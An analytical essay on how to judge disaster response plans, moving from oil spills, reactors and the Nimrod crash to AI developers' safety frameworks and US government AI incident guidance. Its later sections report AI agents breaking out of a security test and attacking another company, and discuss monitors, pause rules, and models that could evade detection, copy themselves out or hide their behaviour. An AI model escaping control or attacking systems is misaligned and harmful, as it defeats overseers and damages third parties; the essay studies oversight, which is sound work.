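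The government did set up a board to act on what it had learned. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence reassured him because it meant that "essentially everything was in hand". But the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that planning lowered somebody's vigilance. Hancock had an interest in saying that others had reassured him, but the gap in the meetings does not depend on his word.

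The evidence on prevention is more mixed. Planners had assumed that containment would fail, so they had little reason to build large-scale testing and tracing. The health department had also paused its research into how East Asian countries used quarantine. South Korea and Taiwan had expanded their ability to test and isolate people after earlier outbreaks, and they used it quickly in 2020. But they had recent experience of dangerous coronaviruses. Britain's health department was also short of staff and money, and might have neglected prevention even if there had been no strategy.

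South Korea's success also shows that a better plan was possible. Much of the British strategy was a bad plan that officials could have corrected, so the harm it did is only indirect evidence about plans for disasters that nobody can manage. Some of the planning was also useful. After Exercise Cygnus, officials worked on an emergency bill for pandemic influenza, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in March 2020.

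### An answer to Guillén

Guillén was probably right that empty plans can make danger worse, but the evidence is uneven. Plans clearly help hazardous activities win approval, although regulators might sometimes have approved the activities anyway. There is good evidence from Britain that an organization can complete plans and exercises without learning from them, and some evidence that this reassures the people in charge. It is plausible that plans crowd out prevention, but money and politics explain the known cases about as well.

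Most of the benefit comes from the work of planning and most of the harm from the promise of control, so an organization can plan without making the promise. Officials in the Hurricane Pam exercise rehearsed for a disaster that they expected to kill tens of thousands of people. A company that needs a licence has much less reason to be so frank, because its plan has to satisfy a regulator.

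## How to tell a workable plan before the disaster

Regulators can reward frank planners only if they can recognize a workable plan before a disaster tests it. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) sets out ten criteria for good planning that a reviewer can largely apply in advance. Quarantelli, a sociologist, co-founded the Disaster Research Center, whose interviews with emergency workers LILCO used at Shoreham. He based the criteria on about four decades of studies.

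The criteria are better at exposing bad plans than at guaranteeing a good response. In *Research Based Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, Quarantelli noted that good planning and good management are only partly correlated. He was writing about community disasters such as floods and chemical fires, and he thought catastrophes differ from disasters as much as disasters differ from everyday emergencies.

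A reviewer of a plan for an extreme event could ask six questions:

1. Has this response ever worked on an event of this kind and size?
2. Would it still work in bad conditions?
3. Are the people, equipment and legal powers in place, in the quantity needed?
4. Have the planners tried it in exercises and published the failures?
5. Do they admit what they could not handle?
6. Does anything follow if the plan fails a review?

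The list combines Quarantelli's criteria, Clarke's cases and later research on safety paperwork, but it does not appear in this form in any of them. A plan that fails on one question may just be a bad plan. To call it a fantasy document, a critic also has to show that the planners promised control they had no means to deliver.

### Has the response worked before?

Planners often look to smaller events to judge whether a disaster plan will work. When Quarantelli's centre studied the American chemical industry, it found many officials who thought that planning for a toxic release only required extending everyday health and safety measures. Boin and Lagadec (2000), in *Preparing for the Future*, argue that crisis preparation, where it is more than symbolic, usually extends an organization's routines for ordinary faults. Those routines suit a known, isolated event that a few specialists can handle.

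Large disasters break such routines. Researchers counted 346 organizations at the scene of a huge fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990. Ambulance crews normally rush each patient to hospital, but doing this with hundreds of casualties can overwhelm the emergency rooms. A reviewer should therefore ask how large each earlier event was and how it ended. Otherwise, planners can pass the review by listing every time they used the method, including the times it failed.

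Even when an event is unprecedented, a reviewer can ask this question about each part of the response. Nobody has evacuated a city after an attack with an engineered virus, but health workers have traced contacts, run isolation wards and vaccinated millions of people. The reviewer can concentrate on the parts that nobody has done, and on whether the parts would work together. Quarantelli warned against planning only for past disasters, and in 1994 he wanted planners to prepare for new kinds involving computers and biotechnology.

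Dividing up the response does not help if an essential part, such as skimming most of a large spill off the open sea, has never worked at anything like the necessary scale. The planners should then promise less, though they may still have good reason to plan. Asking whether each part has worked before can also be too strict a test. In 2009, a reviewer would have called capping a well under 5,000 feet of water unproven, and BP's engineers did it the next year. But the well leaked for nearly three months before they found a method that worked.

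### Bad conditions and the Oil Pollution Act

According to Quarantelli, organizations tend to plan for what they would like to happen. The US National Weather Service once invited him to discuss why citizens paid too little attention to its warnings. He replied that the service should ask why it did not issue warnings that people could take seriously. Its warnings used technical language that meant little to most people, and it eventually changed some of the wording. CREST's *Planned resilience*, which grew out of work in the events industry, similarly criticizes plans because they generally assume highly motivated, perfectly trained staff.

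A reviewer can test a plan by changing its assumptions, for example by supposing that the emergency happens at night or in a storm, with a third of the staff absent or the telephones down. Planners can get round a demand for a worst case by making one feature extreme and leaving the others favourable. When Alaska's regulators insisted on a 200,000-barrel scenario, Alyeska made the spill fifty times larger than in its other scenario but kept the same calm seas and assumed lighter winds.

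Congress closed this loophole in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act defined a tanker's worst case as the loss of its entire cargo in adverse weather. For a facility such as an oil terminal or an offshore rig, the worst case was the largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather. Owners had to plan to remove such a spill "to the maximum extent practicable", and they had to secure the people and equipment in advance, by contract or other approved means.

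The Act did make companies invest in spill response. The oil industry set up the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which keeps vessels, skimmers and boom ready around the American coast, whereas Alyeska's only boom barge was unloaded when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Since the Act passed, no tanker has spilled nearly as much oil in American waters as the Exxon Valdez did. This is probably due mostly to the law's preventive measures, such as double hulls and heavier liability for spills, because a response plan does not stop a ship from running aground.

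The Act was less successful at making promises realistic. The word "practicable" left room for argument, and regulators compared lists of equipment with the size of the spill, which is how BP's 2009 plan for the Gulf won approval. After BP's 2010 spill there, the government required companies that wanted to drill in deep water to show that they could obtain equipment to cap a well at that depth. In July 2012, regulators had the industry's containment company lower a capping device nearly 7,000 feet to the seabed and test it under pressure. This kind of rule is better because the company had to demonstrate one specific ability, although a planned test in good weather is easier than capping a blowout.

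### Time and capacity

Planners may give people a task without checking that they can do it. Security Today (2026) published one writer's account of a planning meeting at which officials announced that the police would secure vaccine distribution across a region. When the writer asked whether the police would have the capacity, the reply was that a provincial plan had made it their responsibility. In a severe outbreak, half the officers might be ill.

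Quarantelli partly disagrees that shortages are the main problem. He wrote that in most disasters the necessary people and materials are nearby or turn up even without planning, and the difficulty is using them well. He made exceptions for very specialized equipment and for catastrophes, when help often has to come from outside. Whether a plan has enough resources therefore matters most for extreme events. Those resources include legal powers, since LILCO's staff could not lawfully direct traffic however many of them there were. Planners can also mistakenly count resources that others are relying on, as the five oil companies did when they all relied on the same contractor's equipment.

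Even adequate resources are useless if they arrive too late. A response can work only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm cannot be undone

and if the responders can do enough work in the time they have:

work done per hour × hours available ≥ work required

Clarke found that responders to the Exxon Valdez spill had less than 1% of the dispersant they needed, so the response would have failed the second condition even with an instant decision. Delay can also add to the work, since an outbreak that doubles every three days is sixteen times larger after twelve days.

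A hypothetical evacuation shows how sensitive the result can be to a plan's assumptions. Suppose a dam above a town of 60,000 people starts to fail, and water will reach the town 12 hours after the first sign of trouble. With 2.5 people in each car, 24,000 cars have to leave. The plan assumes that each of the two roads out can carry 1,500 cars an hour, so the traffic needs 8 hours to clear. Engineers take an hour to confirm the danger, officials take an hour to order the evacuation, and residents take an hour to hear the order and set off. The total is 11 hours, so everyone escapes with an hour to spare.

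| Change to the plan's assumptions | Hours to empty the town | People left when the water arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 |
| Each road carries 1,200 cars an hour | 13 | 6,000 |
| Officials take three hours to decide | 13 | 7,500 |
| 6,000 cars from outside the danger zone join the traffic | 13 | 6,000 |
| All three | 17.5 | 26,400 |

The table assumes that cars from outside the zone mix evenly with the others, and it leaves out hospital patients, who need ambulances and more time. None of the changes is extreme, and the extra cars are the kind of shadow evacuation that happened at Three Mile Island. A planner who privately expected 1,200 cars an hour could turn a failing plan into a passing one by writing 1,500, and a regulator who saw only the total of 11 hours would not notice.

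Reviewers should therefore ask for the whole calculation and repeat it with less favorable figures. They should also check when the plan starts counting time, since planners can make a response look hours shorter by counting from the evacuation order. Quarantelli thought that an appropriate response mattered far more than a fast one, and that responders should get valid information before they act. This is good advice if there is time to follow it, so a sound plan includes the hours needed to find out what is happening.

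### Exercises and reactor drills

Quarantelli saw the written plan as only one part of a planning process that also includes meetings, training and drills. He also found that organizations often use their reports after a disaster to defend what they did. Exercises are therefore more informative if outsiders grade them and publish the results. By contrast, the report on Britain's Exercise Cygnus did not reach the councils' association until 2020.

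American nuclear plants work under stricter rules. Each plant must hold an exercise with state and local governments every two years. FEMA grades how the governments perform and publishes its findings, and a serious failure normally requires a repeat within 120 days. If the problems remain, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut the reactor down.

These exercises uncovered the communication failures at Shoreham years before anyone might have needed LILCO's plan. The preparation has also helped in other emergencies. When a chemical tank exploded at Taft, Louisiana, in December 1982, officials evacuated about 17,000 people with the help of the plan they had written for a nearby reactor. This fits Quarantelli's view that planning should be mostly general, because much the same things persuade people to leave in a flood, a chemical leak or radioactive fallout.

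But an exercise becomes easier once people know what to expect. Reactor drills had become fairly predictable, and in 2011 the Commission required plants to vary them over an eight-year cycle. The scenarios must now include an attack on the plant, an accident that gets worse quickly, and one with little or no release of radiation. Residents still do not evacuate, so the drills don't test whether the roads could handle the traffic or whether families would follow instructions. A good grade is strong evidence that officials can communicate and make decisions, but much weaker evidence that an evacuation would work.

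### Admitting limits

An honest planner should be able to say how large or fast an event would have to be for the response to fail. LILCO's lawyers admitted something like this, but in a legal filing that few residents would have read. Planners can also answer with a general disclaimer, such as that no plan can cover everything, but a regulator can't learn from it which people would be left unprotected.

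Quarantelli thought that nobody can plan for every possibility and that users ignore plans with too much detail, whereas Clarke criticized Alyeska for giving so little detail about how a spill would unfold. Both can be right, because a plan can be exact about its assumptions and limits and still let a fire captain decide how to do the job. People often have to depart from procedures to recover from a crisis, and they can do that more sensibly if they know the assumptions behind the procedures.

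### What happens after a failed review

The last question is whether a bad review has any effect. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae's *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) calls a document an "enabling device" if it allows work to start, for instance by meeting a contract requirement. The paper argues that such a document can lose its connection with the danger it describes, and that people may come to manage the document instead of the danger. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how this could happen but not how often it does. The risk is probably greatest where a regulator checks only that a plan exists.

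Organizations cannot be relied on to correct this themselves. Drennan, McConnell and Stark point out in *Risk and Crisis Management in the Public Sector* that when managers prevent a crisis, nothing happens, so they have little to show for the money. Busy leaders may then give the work a low priority. An outside reviewer can press them to act, but only if a failed review delays approval, costs the organization money or restricts what it may do.

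Officials may be unwilling to impose a severe penalty. In 2003, James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, reviewed the emergency plans for the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York City at the request of the state's governor. He found them inadequate, particularly for a fast release of radiation. That July, FEMA still concluded that the plans gave reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and the reactors kept running. FEMA may have been right on the evidence, but an official whose only choices are to approve a plan or help close a major power plant has a strong reason to approve. A smaller penalty, such as requiring the plant to run at reduced power until the next exercise, would be easier to impose.

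### The Nimrod safety case

Safety engineers have demanded written arguments for longer than emergency planners have. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes using safety cases for AI systems, and describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer has to state the objectives, the argument, the evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other industries use safety cases. Most practitioners think they work, but there is little empirical evidence that they do, and critics say they can create a false sense of assurance.

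The British military's Nimrod patrol aircraft is an example of how that can happen. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

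The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Alaskan officials had been similarly reassured by 12 years without a catastrophic spill.

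In a passage reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competently prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost. The Nimrod document was a bad safety case rather than a fantasy document, because the engineers could have dealt with the danger if they had looked properly. But it met the formal requirement, and its existence made it easier to believe that somebody had done the analysis.

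A reviewer could have seen much of this before the crash. BAE Systems had left many hazards unresolved, with only vague recommendations for further work, so even a careful reader who knew nothing about fuel leaks could have asked why the job was considered finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was supposed to read the file that carefully, and Haddon-Cave criticized it along with BAE Systems and the ministry. Organizations can therefore also claim independent review without providing it. A reviewer needs time to read the evidence and the power to refuse approval.

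The government made changes of this kind after the report. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament he was creating a military aviation authority and changing how the ministry managed airworthiness, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The higher price suggests that the ministry had paid for much less analysis the first time, though it does not prove that the second case was better.

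## What AI developers say they would do in a catastrophe

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks contain much less practical detail than airport operators must include in their emergency plans. OpenAI's 20-page Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, describes what the company would do after a safety incident in about 350 words, on pages 12 and 13. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's main safety policies are almost entirely about prevention.

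### OpenAI's incident plan

OpenAI outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in the framework but has not published the plan itself. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They then decide whether it counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. OpenAI writes on page 13 that response teams investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents." The company will send any legally required report to the authorities "within the required deadlines."

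This leaves unclear who may order a shutdown, which systems staff would turn off, and how soon they would act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, OpenAI's plans also include thresholds for escalating an incident, people who lead the response, and an on-call rotation.

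OpenAI has a good reason to keep the full plan private, since an attacker could study its alarm thresholds. Regulators may know more than the public, because OpenAI describes the framework as a public summary of a longer document it keeps for the EU's code of practice. But the company could name the person in charge without helping an attacker. METR (2025) wrote a template framework for developers that includes a section on "serious incident response readiness", which they could use to say more.

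On page 15, OpenAI claims to have "27/7/365 incident response capabilities," presumably a misprint for "24/7/365." Someone should have caught the error, though it is far less serious than the mention of walruses in BP's plan.

### The thirty-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company tightened its rules after the attack.

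Software now monitors the internal activity of OpenAI's most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

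This is far more workable than the outline in the framework. Staff know who has to act and by when, and they don't have to prove that the danger is real before they stop a run. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response to loss of control, but OpenAI now has one, at least for its own computers. OpenAI has also committed resources to the rule, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

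The rule has some weaknesses. The clock starts only when OpenAI's monitoring system flags the activity, and up to an hour could then pass before anyone stops the model. A connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer a terabyte in less than 14 minutes, so a thief with an open line could copy a large file well within the hour. OpenAI restricts outgoing connections by default, which should make this harder.

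OpenAI wrote these rules in a blog post and promised to update its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities. Under that policy, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A commentator noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet said how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

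OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. It told the public quickly, having come to that conclusion only the night before, but it worked out many of the new security requirements over the same weeks. BP had similarly planned to assemble experts once a well was out of control, though Astra had not yet harmed anyone.

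### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has no section on what the company would do after a catastrophe. The closest passage, on page 16, covers employee reports that Anthropic has broken its own policy. The company promises to investigate promptly and to tell its board if it confirms the report and finds a material safety risk. It also "may provide public notice". On page 7, it promises to give policymakers recommendations for detecting new chemical and biological weapons early and responding to them.

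In December 2025 Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, which covers how it protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents. Its better-known policy therefore lacks a response section partly because Anthropic chose to put that material in a separate document.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "response plan" (p. 6), but the plan starts when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous ability. Staff assess the model and usually add protections. If they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the dangerous level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This may be sensible when an alert comes too early, but it is not a response to a disaster.

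*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* reports that a 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made the company's internal councils responsible for approving these plans. The 2026 version has a new governance section, which a reviewer called thin in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on how the company reports serious incidents. It did find a commitment to notify governments, conditional on the company's own assessment of a model.

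The table compares the passages closest to an emergency response in each company's policy, with OpenAI's August rules included.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | A possible safety incident | A staff report that the company broke its policy | A model approaching a dangerous ability |
| Who acts | Response teams, or the safety, security and research teams for the gravest alerts | The officer in charge of the policy or another executive | Staff, with approval from internal councils in a 2025 version |
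| Who else hears of it | Authorities, if the law requires it | The board in serious cases, and possibly the public | Outside experts "as needed" |
| What stops | The suspicious activity, for the gravest alerts | Depends on the "corrective action" chosen | Depends on the protections chosen |
| How fast | Within about an hour of detection for the gravest alerts | "Promptly" | No time given |

### What a company can switch off

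A developer can stop a model that runs only on computers it controls, and needs nobody's permission. OpenAI did this right after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. This part of the response has therefore worked at a realistic scale, although the attack had already happened.

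It is less clear that a shutdown would work in bad conditions. On page 10 of the framework, OpenAI describes three levels of risk for loss of control. A model at the middle level could reliably evade detection, even by people or software reading its written reasoning. At the highest level, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control," and the model might acquire resources despite active countermeasures. Staff cannot pause a run that never triggers an alert. OpenAI is fairly candid in describing a model that could defeat the company's response, but it does not draw that conclusion in its pages on incidents.

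Pausing a model is also more complicated once it has customers. OpenAI announced the thirty-minute rule before it released Astra, when a pause would mostly have delayed its own researchers. It did not say whether staff would cut off thousands of businesses with as little notice.

OpenAI also tests its defences by hiring outsiders to try to break in, and it is building automated attacks to probe its research environment continuously. These tests can show whether the barriers hold, but they reveal less about whether the people on call would make the right decision during an incident. OpenAI does not mention exercises in its two pages on incidents.

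A stolen model is much harder to deal with. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. All three companies discuss theft mainly as something to prevent. OpenAI lists encryption, constant monitoring and a rule that several people must approve access (p. 15). Anthropic discusses how strong its security should be against different thieves (pp. 6–9). Google DeepMind acknowledges that criminals could use a stolen model to cause harm (p. 2) and later discusses preventing the theft (p. 9).

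OpenAI's unpublished plan for cybersecurity incidents may go further, and so may Anthropic's compliance framework. But none of the companies cites a case of anyone recovering a stolen model, and it is hard to see how they could recover one. A company has no legal power to search other people's computers, and a thief can make a second copy in minutes. The same problems apply to a model that escapes and copies itself.

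In its framework, OpenAI promises to "contain incidents," which is more naturally read as a promise that staff would contain problems on the company's own systems. But on page 3, OpenAI defines the risks it is planning for as including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses, so a reader could take the later promise to cover a disaster of that size in the outside world. OpenAI could clarify this by adding a sentence.

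Otherwise, the companies claim little control over events outside their own organizations. On page 6, Anthropic writes that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers." On page 10, it declines to guarantee on its own the safety of much more advanced AI. Alyeska made no similar admission about a large oil spill. A plan that makes no promise about a stolen model is not a fantasy document on that point, but it has a serious gap.

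Developers could fill some of this gap with promises they could keep. They could promise to warn likely targets within a set number of hours of a model's theft, tell governments exactly what the stolen model can do, and help defenders find the weaknesses it would exploit. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a law that would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they happen. That would be a useful start, and a company could make the same promise without waiting for a law.

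### Scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI graded the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each developer on every criterion and explained each score with quotations.

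A company's total is a weighted average of its marks:

score = Σ *w*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is the company's mark on criterion *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. No company has shown that it can do all of these things at once, but each was already a commitment at one or more of the companies.

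Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, came last with 8%. It mentioned a role similar to a chief risk officer but did not describe it in detail, so outsiders would have trouble working out who was responsible in an emergency. Cohere was not unusual in this. The median score for having such an officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

These grades cover risk management as a whole, and emergency response is only a small part of that. For example, "containment" in this study means keeping a model from being stolen or copying itself out, which is mostly prevention. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for making a commitment without judging how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score with a confident plan that would not work, while one that honestly promised little would score badly. The three policies in the table above all came out after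 the study's last revision in March 2026, so the grades apply to earlier versions.

Some of their findings do concern response. They judged that measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped," with companies mostly describing research they hope to do. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions. OpenAI's two pages on incidents contain "as appropriate", "if necessary" and "if needed".

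In California, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum is a thousandth of the $1 billion in yearly research spending that Anthropic suggested as one mark of a large developer. Because vague promises are harder to break, the law gives companies some reason to keep their language vague.

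### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to make a much stronger promise, pledging in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

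Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten policy on 24 February without this pledge, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. On page 3 of the July version, it explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

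The new commitments, on page 17, depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it believes it has lost that lead. It will also delay if all its main competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In a later update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

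Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would not stop the rest. But every other developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody will pause first. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to solve this problem. It can work only if companies can see and trust one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies.

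Withdrawing a promise the company might not have kept also has some merit. An unconditional pledge to pause could have reassured the public for years and then failed the first time a rival pulled ahead. Anthropic replaced its pledge openly and gave reasons, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. However, the old pledge was useful to critics because it did not depend on what other companies were doing.

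Anthropic did later slow down voluntarily. According to Business Standard, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pre-training (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). He said no security incident had prompted the decision.

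Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. Until the period ends, the company will not use the model for research on improving future models. This gives staff a chance to notice dangerous behaviour before the model influences its successor, but 14 days may not be long enough if the model can hide what it is doing.

The six-week delay suggests that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage for safety even when no rule requires it. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do in an emergency, because Amodei could choose the delay's timing and length. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for limits on how far AI systems can surpass human intelligence and for common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones.

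### Rehearsing the day after

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. According to the article, the executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected something major within six to twelve months.

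The exercises included worst cases, but the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress quickly. Executives assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down. They knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time and wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios." The spokesperson added that OpenAI did not treat these scenarios as inevitable and used them to prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

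Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* described the companies as building contingency plans. That description is generous if the companies were mainly preparing for Congress. ExxonMobil's spill plan similarly gave more attention to dealing with the press than to removing oil. But investigators could read that plan, whereas Curi relied on private accounts of unpublished exercises. The companies may also rehearse technical responses with other staff, and OpenAI's reply is too general to show whether it does.

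It is legitimate for AI developers to prepare to talk to Congress after a disaster. Legislators would have to act quickly on a subject many of them do not know well, and developers would have information they need. A company that wanted to be useful would also tell them beforehand what it could not do. Axios mentioned a proposal for a mandatory kill switch on advanced AI. The proposal has some support in both parties and in the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Many capable models are already free to download, as executives preparing for the aftermath know.

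If insiders really expect a major event within a year, they have a strong reason to publish more of their response plans now. Utilities and banks could then learn what help a developer would give them and what they would have to do themselves.

### Prevention documents for a new field

Developers wrote their frameworks mainly to prevent disasters, so it is somewhat unfair to grade them as emergency plans. Google DeepMind describes its framework on page 2 as based on "early and evolving research". Anthropic writes on page 4 that it cannot yet describe in great detail the tests and safeguards it will need. It has also found that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid. This finding is close to Quarantelli's advice against planning in too much detail.

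Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to learn from accidents, while AI developers are trying to prepare for abilities that no model has had, and they may not get a second chance after some disasters.

Developers can also reasonably leave an outbreak to health authorities and a damaged grid to electricity companies. A developer that claimed it could run either response would be much closer to writing a fantasy document than one that focused on keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

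But newness explains some gaps better than others. In Stelling and colleagues' study, combining the best practices for analysing and evaluating risk would have earned only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Combining the best governance practices would have earned 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Companies can borrow governance from older industries, because it consists largely of deciding who is responsible, who can overrule them and who checks their work.

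Developers could fill many of the gaps in their plans without having experienced an AI catastrophe. For example, a company can already write down who may order a shutdown, or which government office to call and within how many hours. About a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set a time limit for pausing a suspicious model, which it could have done before the attack.

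## What governments say they would do in an AI catastrophe

A developer can switch off its own computers, but a government usually has to restore a power grid, treat people infected with an engineered virus, or order a company to stop a model it wants to keep running. By December 2026, several governments had told AI developers when to report an incident but had decided much less about what officials would do with the report.

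### American guidance for incidents

The main federal text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the National Security Agency, the standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The document lists ten voluntary practices. Companies should build technical controls, train their staff, monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence, shut down the activity and strengthen containment before restarting. They should also work with anyone affected, notify the government and tell the public.

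This is a sensible sequence, adapted from existing guidance on computer security. It includes the step Gruetzemacher stressed, making sure containment holds before anything resumes. The agencies describe the methods as emerging and expect new techniques to change the details.

The document is mainly for organizations that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Its definition of an "SI control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or security measures, but not actions that a hostile outsider directed. The definition therefore leaves out a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus, or hackers who use one to attack a water system, although misuse accounts for much of what governments fear from AI.

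The guidance also leaves nearly all the work to companies. It creates no power to order a shutdown, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

Officials have far more practice responding to cyberattacks by people. A 2016 national plan gave the FBI the job of pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security the job of helping the victim. This division of work would be useful in an AI-driven attack on a utility, at least until victims outnumbered the specialists available to help them.

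### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that they promised strong internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The companies later agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

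These promises are easy to check because they have dates. The companies promised to watch their own models, but did not say what they or the government would do if a model escaped anyway.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, so its recommendations are due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. At that meeting it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists energy, transport,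 water and emergency services among the areas it will study. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, objected that Congress had not authorized it.

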